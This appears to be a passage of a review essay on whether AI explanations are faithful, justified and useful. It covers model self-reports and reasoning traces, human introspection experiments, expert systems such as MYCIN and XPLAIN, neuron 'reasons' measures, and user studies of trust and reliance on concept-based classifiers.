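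Training can make models better at reporting what influenced their answers. Zhou and colleagues trained models on their own responses, replacing the last line with a correct statement of whether a suggestion had influenced the answer. They worked this out from the model's answers without the suggestion. Their score averages the share of influential suggestions that a model names and the share of irrelevant ones that it leaves out, so guessing gives 0.50. Training raised the scores of four open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Training one of them to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, which users don't see, gave 0.74 for the reasoning but left the final answer at 0.50. Training only on users' suggestions made the model worse at reporting when it had relied on a search result.

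*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) pursues the same aim with reinforcement learning. It rewards a model for mentioning a factor if and only if the factor changed the decision, so the model can't earn a high reward just by mentioning every factor.

A model can correctly report that it relied on a suggestion without inspecting how it made the decision. For example, it might learn that it tends to follow suggestions on obscure questions, and then report reliance whenever a question is obscure. Zhou and colleagues therefore claim that their method is accurate, but not that it involves introspection.

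### Inside the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers usually test whether this reasoning causes the answer by changing a step in the text and checking whether the answer changes. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) argues that the answer may change only because the altered text no longer makes sense. The paper's own test copies the model's internal activations for an altered step into the original run, at that step's position, and checks whether the model then gives the answer that the altered step implies. The paper finds that the usual test overstates how much the stated steps cause the answer.

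*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared the internal concepts active when five models reasoned in writing with those active when they answered directly. The overlap was generally high, but the effect of suppressing the shared concepts on the answer varied a great deal from layer to layer. An explanation can therefore involve the same concepts as the decision even where those concepts do little to produce the decision.

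Asking a model for an explanation may also change its decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, notes that such a request can make a model's answers less accurate. It argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models' explanations, partly because they rarely measure the prompt's effect separately.

### Predicting the next answer

The most favourable results come from testing whether explanations help someone predict what a model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, based on a short description. Other language models then predicted the answer for a similar patient who differed in at most two details. They made one prediction from the first answer alone and another with the explanation as well. The measure is

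gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that explanations remove, so raising accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of 33%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Explanations also sometimes misled the predictors. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong when they had the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

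Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations of its own answers help predictors more than another model's explanations would. They replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The predictors' gains fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. The drop appeared in all five model families, and they take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the replacement explanations still provided about 88% to 95% of the benefit, so the predictors benefit mostly from a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer.

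The benefit also depends on the questions. Luo and colleagues used the same measure on their quiz questions and found gains below zero, so the explanations made predictions worse. A model may explain a diagnosis by citing symptoms that did affect it, and still leave out a hint that decided its answer to a quiz question.

### People's reports of their own reasons

People don't reliably pass such tests either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain their choices often name whatever cause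 seems likely, which an observer could do just as well. Similarly, language models have only a small advantage over outsiders.

In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the wrong photograph had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness. Hendricks and colleagues' bird system did something similar with the mislabelled swallow.

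A person who knows a rule may not be using it. In 1991, Scott Allen and Lee Brooks taught people a rule for sorting drawings of imaginary animals by features such as their legs and spots. The participants made many more errors when a new animal looked like a familiar one from the other class, even though the rule gave a clear answer. Brooks and other colleagues found a related effect among doctors, who diagnosed skin conditions more accurately after seeing a similar-looking case of the same condition. A naturalist who says an animal is a spider "because it has eight legs" may likewise have recognised it by its resemblance to other spiders.

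### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, cite evidence that human decisions are often opaque. They worry that automated decisions are held to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because people overestimate how transparent human decisions can be. Psychological research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, reported by Young (2022), supports this explanation. It attributes the greater concern about algorithms to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide.

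Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. The concern is therefore mistaken.

The experiments on people only partly support the first premise. They show that people can be wrong about their reasons without noticing, but they do not show how often this happens when people have worked through a decision step by step. Someone who counts an animal's legs aloud before naming it takes a deliberate step that others can observe, unlike someone choosing between identical stockings.

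The second premise is weaker. If a judge and a program are equally opaque, it may be right to demand more of both. The program's opacity is also much easier to reduce, because a developer can run it again with one detail changed, or set a single score to zero, while a judge can't decide the same case a thousand times with no memory of the earlier decisions. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend higher transparency standards for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

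Another reply is that although people often misreport what caused their decisions, others can hold them to the reasons they give. If a naturalist calls an animal a spider because it has eight legs, a colleague can point to a tick, which has eight legs but isn't a spider. The naturalist then has to add a condition or withdraw the reason. People also tend to act on reasons they have given in front of others, so the naturalist may well count the legs next time, even if the leg count didn't produce the first decision.

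The writer's sentences about one picture don't influence the label of the next. Similarly, GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures didn't determine its answer to the other version of the dilemma. A concept layer does apply its reasons consistently, since the same weights or rules connect the scores to the label for every picture. But it applies the score rather than the named concept, so the layer whose "eight legs" unit responds to webs would keep labelling flies in webs as spiders, "because they have eight legs", until someone corrected that unit.

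## Whether the stated reason is a good justification

The reason a classifier states may be the real cause of its output without being a good justification for it. A classifier could count legs accurately, label every eight-legged animal "spider" and give the leg count as its reason. Its explanations would pass every test of what caused the output, but it would label scorpions as spiders.

### Conditions on a good reason

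"It has eight legs" supports the label "spider" only if it is true of the animal in the picture. If the spider has lost a leg, the label is right but the reason is false, though still true of spiders in general, and a user who counts seven legs may reject both. Vision-language models often give the usual count for a kind of animal even when the one pictured differs.

The reason also has to separate spiders from other animals that might be in the picture. Scorpions, most mites and harvestmen (long-legged arachnids that people often mistake for spiders) have eight legs too. Eight legs is a sufficient reason for "spider" in Miller's table only because the table doesn't include these other animals.

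The strength of the reason depends on how common other eight-legged animals are. Suppose a collection has photographs of 100 animals: 60 spiders, 20 other eight-legged arachnids and 20 insects. The probability that a randomly chosen photograph shows a spider is 0.60. Eighty of the animals have eight legs, and 60 of those are spiders, so learning that the animal has eight legs raises the probability to 60/80, or 0.75. That may be good enough for captions in a photo album, though one in four of those captions would be wrong.

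Now suppose a soil sample contains 10 spiders, 70 mites and 20 insects. Having eight legs still counts in favour of "spider", because it raises the probability that an animal is a spider from 0.10 to 0.125, but anyone who believed the label for that reason would usually be mistaken.

A second feature can make up for much of this. Spiders, unlike scorpions, mites and harvestmen, have a narrow waist between the two parts of the body. Ants have one too, so a waist is not enough by itself either. But if only 2 of the 20 other arachnids in the photographs have a narrow waist, then 60 of the 62 animals with both features are spiders, and the probability that an animal with both is a spider is about 0.97.

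Even a reason that strong can stop being a good one when the user learns something else. A plastic toy can have eight legs and a narrow waist, and once the user notices the seam left by the mould, neither feature is a reason to think the picture shows a living spider. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives an example from the medical diagnosis program MYCIN. A certain rash is normally evidence that *Neisseria* bacteria are causing a patient's meningitis, but if the patient also has leukaemia, the leukaemia may be causing the rash. MYCIN's rule therefore applies only to patients without leukaemia. Doctors could foresee that exception, but nobody could list every toy, drawing and tattoo that looks like a spider.

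### Having a reason and using it

A person can have a good reason to believe something but believe it for a bad one. In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri imagines two jurors who have heard the same strong evidence that a defendant is guilty. One believes it because of the evidence, and the other because the defendant looks suspicious. Philosophers say that the claim has *propositional* justification for both jurors, since both have good reasons to believe it, but that only the first juror's belief has *doxastic* justification, since it is based on those reasons.

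Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief rest on one reason and not another. The most common answer is that the reason has to cause the belief, but causing it isn't always enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives an example from Alvin Plantinga in which someone sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea and scalds his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped to cause that belief but isn't his evidence for it. Kevin McCain tries to exclude such cases by counting only direct causes. To identify them, he asks whether changing the reason would change the belief if the other causes stayed fixed. Researchers do something similar when they set a concept score to zero.

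Keith Lehrer argued that a belief can rest on a reason that doesn't cause it. In his example, a superstitious lawyer believes his client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. He then finds a complicated but correct argument for the same conclusion. The murder is so grisly that the argument alone could not overcome his wish to see the case closed, so only his faith in the cards sustains the belief. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Marshall Swain tried to accommodate the example by letting a belief rest on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent. Alvin Goldman found the example unconvincing because the lawyer's belief results solely from his faith in the cards.

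A classifier could be in the lawyer's position. Suppose it recognises spiders by their overall look and has a backup leg counter that takes over only if the first method fails. Swain's account seems to imply that its labels rest on the legs as well. That would mislead users, because a moth that looks like a jumping spider would be labelled "spider" without the classifier counting its legs. Goldman's stricter view is more useful for a classifier.

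*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists another account, which appeals to what people would say if asked for their reasons. By that standard, a system that recognises spiders by their look and then writes a sentence about legs would be relying on the legs simply because it writes the sentence.

Turri's main point is that a belief based on a good reason can still be unjustified, because the believer may use the reason badly. One of his characters knows that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. He concludes that the Spurs will win, but by a rule that lets him infer anything from any two premises. A predictor could have the same flaw. Suppose it outputs "spider" whenever any two concept scores are high, and for one picture these are "eight legs" and "wingless". Setting the leg score to zero would change the label, so the label depends on that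 score. But the predictor would also output "spider" if the two high scores were "six legs" and "four wings".

Turri proposes that a person has justification available for a claim because they have some way of coming to believe it that would give them a justified belief. If we apply this to machines, a system without a leg detector doesn't have "eight legs" available as a reason, however often it prints the words. Its user may well have that reason available. If the legs are visible and the user counts them, the user's belief rests on the legs, even though the system reached the label in another way. A user who accepts the sentence without looking is trusting the system, which is a better basis for belief the more often the system is right. For such a system, "count the legs" would be a more honest message than "because it has eight legs".

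### How strongly a neuron speaks for "spider"

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb has developed a mathematical theory that treats reasons as something like forces, which push towards or away from a claim and can be added together. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) apply this theory to individual neurons in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*.

Their calculation starts with a set of cases, such as the 100 photographs, and a probability for each. A neuron's *reasons vector* lists its activation in every case. To update the probabilities, one multiplies each by e raised to the power of the neuron's activation in that case, then rescales them so that they add up to 1. The strength with which the neuron "speaks for" a claim is

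strength = ½ × log(odds of the claim after the update / odds before)

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A negative strength means that the neuron is evidence against the claim.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 for every eight-legged animal and 0 for every insect. The odds of "spider" start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. Since e² is about 7.39, they become

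(60 × 7.39) / (20 × 7.39 + 20) ≈ 2.64

The strength is ½ × log(2.64/1.5), or about 0.28. A higher activation would raise it toward 0.35 but never above that, because the neuron can't separate spiders from the other arachnids. If all 40 other animals were insects, the strength would be 1 and would grow without limit as the activation increased.

The same formula can give a high strength to a reason few people would expect. Suppose another neuron has an activation of 2 for webs, and webs appear in 50 of the 60 spider pictures and 5 of the other 40. Its strength for "spider" is about 0.63, more than twice that of the leg neuron. In this collection, "because it is on a web" is the better reason, but it would fail in a collection of spiders on bare walls.

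Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on a small network that classifies handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, using 1,024 pictures as the cases. Neurons in the early layers counted only weakly for or against any digit, while each output neuron counted strongly for its own digit and against the others.

To test whether these strengths reflect what the network does, they took pictures of one digit and altered the 20 neurons, out of 128 in a late layer, that were the strongest evidence against that digit. For nine of the ten digits, the network's answer changed every time. They then tried to make the network output a particular digit for pictures of other digits by altering the 20 neurons that were the strongest evidence for it. This worked about 60% of the time for seven of the digits. The second result is more impressive, because many kinds of damage could make a network give a wrong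 answer, but few would make it give a particular one. They don't report what happens when 20 randomly chosen neurons are altered instead.

They also trained a network to have stronger reasons by adding a term to the loss that shrinks as each output neuron more strongly supports its own digit. Accuracy stayed at 99.1%, and they could now make the network output a chosen digit 60% to 80% of the time, for each of the ten digits. The network was also more accurate than an ordinary one on pictures with noise designed to cause errors, getting 78.6% right compared with 69.9% at one noise level, and 44.6% compared with 27.1% at a higher level. A different added term raised the success rate for choosing the output to well above 90% for nine digits but didn't help against this noise, so stronger reasons in this sense don't always make a network more robust.

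The researchers trained a network on census data from Alabama to predict whether people earned more than a threshold amount, and penalised any difference between men and women in how strongly its output indicated a high income. The penalty didn't reduce accuracy. It reduced that difference when the threshold was $25,000, and improved one standard measure of fairness when the threshold was $50,000.

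The last test used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model that correctly classified 91.2% of excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. Changing ten of the 896 numbers in its last layer reversed 97.9% of its correct "positive" answers and 98.6% of its correct "negative" ones. The ten were the five that counted most towards the answer and the five that counted most against it.

Hornischer and Leitgeb acknowledge that they tested many kinds of task in little depth, and that bigger models and harder tasks still need to be tested. Their measure of a reason's strength also describes how the network tends to classify, which may differ from how it should. If four neurons all respond to the same web, adding up their reasons vectors counts the web four times. A person would be wrong to count one witness's testimony four times, but the sum may still describe the network accurately.

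### MYCIN and the tetracycline rule

A system without hidden numbers can still fail to give a good justification. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s had no neurons. People wrote their rules by hand, in terms that experts used, and the programs could print every step. MYCIN, the best known, advised physicians on treating infections.

The program's explanations developed from a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the program's developer, Edward Shortliffe, had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At a research meeting, the team realised that an English version would give a physician a partial justification for the program's questions.

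Clancey reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN prompts a physician to enter whether a patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The physician types "WHY" three times. The program's output explains that the answer will help to determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed, which will help to determine whether the patient has received corticosteroids, which is relevant to identifying the organisms causing the meningitis. Each explanation cites the rule involved.

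Such a system can answer only by moving from one rule to the next. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* has a similar dialogue about electrical wiring, which ends with the program answering "Because that is what you asked me!" The textbook adds that the chain of rules justifies the program's question if all the rules are reasonable, but MYCIN could not show that its own rules were.

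Clancey's main example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth, but the program contained none of this explanation. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls writing an essay in 1975 about why the rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct.

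In that later account he gives the age as 7. Someone who has only the rule can't tell which age is right, or whether a year matters, because they don't know to check when the teeth stop developing.

MYCIN's trace was faithful, because those rules did produce the advice, but it sometimes included things that had no medical significance. The program tried rules in the order in which people had entered them, so it could ask about alcohol before steroids only because one rule had a lower number than another. The strength of a rule could also be hard to interpret. Steroids counted as evidence for the bacterium *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.4, but such numbers reflected both how likely a diagnosis was and how important it was to consider when choosing a treatment.

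When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, many had no answer either, or gave one slowly and tentatively. Some popular justifications were false. Medical students learned to think of bacteria "eating glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research has discredited that explanation, but the sign is still useful. A student could therefore reach the right diagnosis from good evidence and justify it with a convincing but false explanation.

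Clancey thinks that rules which identify something by its properties need less support than rules about causes, and that it is reasonable just to state the property. An example is "eight legs, so a spider". To use this rule, people need to know which other animals have eight legs, but not how spiders evolved. In 1993 he suggested that a justification should also record what was wrong with earlier versions of the rule. If the rule "eight legs and no stinger" came with a note that the old version had labelled scorpions as spiders, users would have some idea where to expect the next mistake.

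### Restoring the missing ground

Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* addresses this problem with a program that advised physicians on digitalis, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat but is poisonous in large doses. An earlier version could list its steps but had no information about why they made sense. For a patient with a thyroid disorder, it reported that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added the disorder to a list. When medical staff tried it in 1979, one asked why it wanted to reduce the dose temporarily, and Swartout had to answer the question himself. He compares the program to someone who can bake a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

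His solution, XPLAIN, was a program that wrote the advisory program. It had a model of the domain, with facts such as that low potassium and digitalis can both lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. It also had general principles, such as giving less of a drug to patients with a condition that worsens the drug's harmful effects. XPLAIN searched the model for conditions that fitted this principle, found low potassium and high calcium among others, and wrote code to check for each. It recorded how every step had come about.

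When a physician asked why the new program needed a patient's potassium level, it used that record to explain the danger and the reduction in dose. If the physician then asked about calcium, it gave a shorter answer that mentioned the similarity.

These answers were justifications if the model was right about the heart. They also correctly explained why the code existed, because XPLAIN had written it for those reasons. A similar program for spiders, if its model included scorpions, would have a reason to add another condition to the rule "eight legs, so a spider", since scorpions also have eight legs.

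A neural classifier has no such record, and a model added afterwards can't supply one. The leg score may have a large weight only because the training pictures included no scorpions.

### A line of explanation

Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls XPLAIN's explanations excellent but thinks they best suited the engineers who build expert systems. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, make a similar complaint about explanation tools that print little more than a trace. They separate the *line of reasoning*, which the expert system follows, from a *line of explanation*, which a second problem-solving process constructs. This process starts with some elements of the original reasoning and looks for plausible connections between them, using other information if necessary. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated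 Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, take a reconstructive approach to explaining plans for machining parts.

Wick writes that if the system's actual strategy is too complicated for a user, the explanation can substitute one that is easier to understand. He thinks this is closer to how human experts explain themselves, since they often remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from textbooks. Such an explanation may be an excellent argument for the conclusion without accurately describing how it was reached.

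Wick also saw an advantage in the separation. When an expert system has learned rules from experience, trying to justify them independently may reveal exceptions that the learning process missed. For example, trying to derive "eight legs, so a spider" from a good model of arachnids would reveal that scorpions also have eight legs. But this helps only if the system reports the failure. A system that keeps searching until it finds a convincing argument would hide the exception.

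Every step in all these programs was symbolic. Explicit symbols made MYCIN's trace faithful, but they didn't supply its medical grounds. They also didn't stop a reconstructed argument from differing from the reasoning it described. A semantic layer can have the same gaps even if all its concepts are named accurately.

### Is a good record enough?

Some philosophers deny that a justified belief needs a reason that anyone can state. A favourite example is the chicken sexer, who sorts newly hatched chicks by sex and, in the philosophers' version, is nearly always right but can't say how. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, according to *process reliabilism*, a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. On this view, the chicken sexers' beliefs are justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes a broader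 family of views, on which any adequate account of justification has to mention reliability or something else that makes true beliefs likely.

This gives defenders of accurate black boxes a strong argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they had good evidence that it worked. In the collection of 100 photographs, a rule that labelled every eight-legged animal "spider" would make 20 mistakes, while an opaque classifier with 95% accuracy would make 5. If a classifier with a good record on similar pictures calls an animal a spider, that is then a better reason to believe the label than the animal's eight legs, even though it doesn't describe the animal.

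On this view, "eight legs" is useful mainly if it shows when the classifier is reliable. Suppose the classifier is right 98% of the time when its leg score is high and 70% of the time otherwise. Users should then pay attention to the leg score, whatever the neuron responds to.

It is hard to say which photographs count as "pictures like this one". A classifier that is right about 950 of 1,000 photographs can be wrong about every moth that mimics a jumping spider, if there are only ten of them. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The process that produces a belief belongs to many types, some reliable and some not, and it is unclear which type should count. A reason about the particular animal can help, because a user who checks it and counts six legs on the moth learns that the classifier's general record is a poor guide to this picture.

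### Reasons that people can contest

The argument from reliability is about what to believe, and it is less convincing when a label leads someone to act against another person. Suppose customs officers seize a parcel because software has labelled its contents as a spider that is illegal to import. If they tell the recipient that the software is right 95% of the time, she can question how they measured that, but she can't use what she knows about her parcel to dispute the figure. Everyone whose parcel they seize would get the same answer. If they say instead that the object in the parcel has eight legs, she can reply that it is a scorpion or a plastic toy.

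In *Explaining reasoning*, Southwick (1991) proposed a similar standard for expert systems. He thought an explanation should enable users either to refute a conclusion or to understand it well enough to take responsibility for acting on it. An explanation may make users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it. Southwick was concerned with the people who use a system, but his standard seems to apply even more to people who have to live with its decisions. European data protection law already gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

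Demanding reasons can make decisions less accurate. If the officers replaced the accurate classifier with the leg rule because people can contest the rule more easily, they would seize more parcels by mistake. It would be better to keep the classifier and require a reason that someone can check before the officers seize a parcel. Software that sorts holiday photos doesn't need to meet that requirement.

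The stated reason also has to affect the decision. If the classifier relies on webs or overall appearance, it might output "spider" even if the recipient proved that the animal has six legs. Her objection would succeed only if the officers had committed to releasing the parcel when their stated reason was false. They could honour that commitment without changing the software, by opening the parcel and counting the legs. Their decision would then depend on the number of legs, whatever the classifier had used, but they would still need an answer if she pointed out that scorpions also have eight legs.

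## Whether people accept these explanations, and what acceptance shows

A customs officer who reads "spider, because it has eight legs" on her screen can accept that explanation in at least four ways. She may find it satisfying because it seems to answer her question. She may come to trust the software. She may follow its advice and seize the parcel. Or she may make better decisions with the explanation than without it, and mistakenly seize fewer parcels that contain toys or scorpions. User studies measure all four, and a result about one often doesn't predict the others well.

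### Satisfaction, trust, reliance and better decisions

Researchers usually measure satisfaction and trust with questionnaires. They call following a system's advice *reliance*, and following its wrong advice *over-reliance*, as *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) explains. Some studies also treat reliance as a sign of trust. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) measured trust both by what people reported and by how often they changed their own prediction to match the model's. But reliance doesn't always show trust, because an officer in a hurry may follow software that she doesn't trust.

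*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) defines *appropriate* reliance as following a system when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. If the software is right about 80 parcels in 100, an officer who always follows it is also right about 80. To do better, she has to correct more mistakes than she adds by overruling the software when it is right. An explanation that only makes her more compliant can raise her accuracy to 80% at most.

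### Empty reasons at the copying machine

The best-known evidence that people accept reasons because of their form is an experiment in a university library. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard either a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants a copying machine. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

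| Favour | Agreed, no reason | Agreed, empty reason | Agreed, real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but it made no difference when the favour was large. Langer and her colleagues concluded that people follow a script, agreeing to a favour if it comes with a reason, until a request is demanding enough to make them think.

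The evidence for this famous result is limited, as each of the small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people. Gelman (2024) points out in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* that, with both sizes of favour combined, 50% of people agreed when given the empty reason and 37.5% when given none, a difference of 12.5 points with a standard error of about 11. The 33-point difference for small favours is just over two standard errors, but with such small groups and so many possible comparisons, some large difference could easily have arisen by chance.

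*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reports new copying-machine experiments. People agreed less often when the reason was something the experimenter could control ("because I don't want to wait") than when it wasn't ("because I feel really sick"), so they must have taken in what the reason said. The wording and conditions differed from the original, so this is only a partial replication. Langer's group replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is a much weaker claim than the popular one that any sentence with "because" in it will get people to agree.

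### Empty reasons from an app

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants got no explanations, ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten got real ones, which described the calculations and gave the system's level of certainty.

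The median rating for "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 out of 5 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. Eight of the ten people given empty explanations said they felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of the ten given real ones. Four people in each of these two groups chose the salad, while nobody without explanations did.

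The salad result is weak. If four of the twenty people in the first two groups were going to choose salad anyway, all four would end up in the same group by chance about 9% of the time. One of the "empty" sentences also contained a promise that users would "reach the best result with the recommendation". The four people who then chose salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise. The feeling of having understood is harder to explain this way, since the sentences contained almost nothing to understand. Eiband and colleagues sensibly suggest that future studies compare real explanations with empty ones, as well as with none.

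### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran a much larger test with concept bottleneck models. After exclusions, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and 342 sorted photographs of sparrows into two species, Le Conte's and Savannah. Each person classified ten items without feedback. The model classified eight of the ten correctly.

One group worked alone, and a second saw the model's label. A third saw the label and six named concepts, in boxes that were blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it hadn't. The fourth could also click on a box to change it, which could change the label. The bird concepts, such as "white throat", were easy to check by eye, but the email concepts, such as "operational tone", took more judgement.

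| Share classified correctly | No help | Label only | Label and concepts | Label and editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| All sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Sparrows the model got right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Sparrows the model got wrong | about 69% | about 55% | about 50% | 60% |

The paper gives the 60% in the last row. The other three figures in that row can be calculated from the paper's averages, because everyone saw eight sparrows that the model got right and two that it got wrong.

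On emails, all three groups with help did significantly better than the group without it, but not significantly better than each other. On sparrows, both groups with concepts did significantly better than people working alone (p = 0.016 and p = 0.005, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the help had no effect), while the label-only group did not (p = 0.51). These results don't show that the concepts helped more than the label, because the differences between the concept groups and the label-only group weren't significant either. Someone who copied the model would have scored 80%, so even 83% is a small gain over copying.

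The best evidence that concepts help people notice errors comes from the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw fixed concepts classified 68% of these correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). Only two in every ten emails were of this kind, so the 13-point advantage adds less than 3 points to the overall score, which is why the totals hardly differ. The finding also looks fragile, because the group with editable concepts saw the same boxes but didn't do significantly better than the label-only group on these emails. On the sparrows, people with fixed concepts correctly classified only about half of those the model got wrong, which was worse than people did alone, though not significantly.

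The concept groups may have scored well on sparrows for another reason. Everyone saw three example photographs of each species, but only the concept groups also read a list of features and the species each one suggested, such as a striped chest for a Savannah sparrow. They could have used this list as a field guide and ignored the model. Testing this would have required a group with the list but no model.

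Bogani and colleagues also excluded 209 of the 551 people in the sparrow study, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed a check, 130 were in the group without help, so those who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive. If so, the study understates the benefit of help. The researchers also assigned the last 151 people to whichever groups were short of participants, but leaving these people out didn't change the results.

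### The people who edited

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 on emails and 30 of 86 on sparrows). Excluding them raises the editable group's accuracy on sparrows from 83% to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). People also classified more sparrows correctly when they edited at least one concept (88%) than when they edited none (79%). On emails, editing made no significant difference.

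Self-selection could account for some of this. Dropping the people who never clicked probably removes the least engaged members of one group, while equally unengaged people stay in the label-only group because nothing identifies them. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it can't be the whole explanation, since the same exclusion brought no comparable gain on emails. Their argument is only a partial answer, because effort may improve accuracy more with unfamiliar birds than with emails. The people who edited also weren't significantly more accurate on sparrows than those who saw fixed boxes (p = 0.71), so the study doesn't show that editing itself helped.

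It does show that people can often tell when a visible concept is wrong. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. On emails, where the concepts were vaguer, they changed 22% and 9%.

Trust in the model did not rise with more explanation. People who edited concepts gave lower ratings than the label-only groups on one of eight questionnaire statements, "The system can perform the task better than a novice human user". Their median rating out of 7 was 3.5 against 4 on emails, and 4 against 5 on sparrows. Both differences were significant, but the same self-selection applies here, since these people chose to edit. A little less trust seems reasonable in people who had looked closely at a system that was wrong a fifth of the time. On sparrows, people with editable concepts were more confident in their own answers than people working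 alone.

Some of the boxes were labelled with different features from the ones the model had learned. The researchers trained the "crested head" detector on labels for a brown crown, and the "warm-coloured eyebrow" detector on the colour of the nape (the back of the neck). On test pictures of the two species, the crown detector found only 30% of the brown crowns, and half of its detections were wrong. Participants who read "crested head" as a reason for the label therefore read an unfaithful explanation, but their group still did better than people working alone. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's point that an explanation can help people decide without being faithful.

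Wrong concepts may have led some people to reject correct labels, though. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrows that the model labelled correctly, people with fixed boxes tended to reject the label more often as the number of wrongly detected concepts rose, while people who could edit the boxes did not. The difference between the two groups was small but significant (p = 0.042).

### Doctors, card players and long lists

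Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, ran two smaller studies. In the first, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten pictures using a concept model that was right about seven of them. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time when they edited no concepts, which was more often than its accuracy justified, and with its original label 66% of the time when they did edit. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that editing helps people adjust their trust, but participants may equally have edited concepts because they already doubted the label. Their accuracy was almost the same whether or not they edited concepts.

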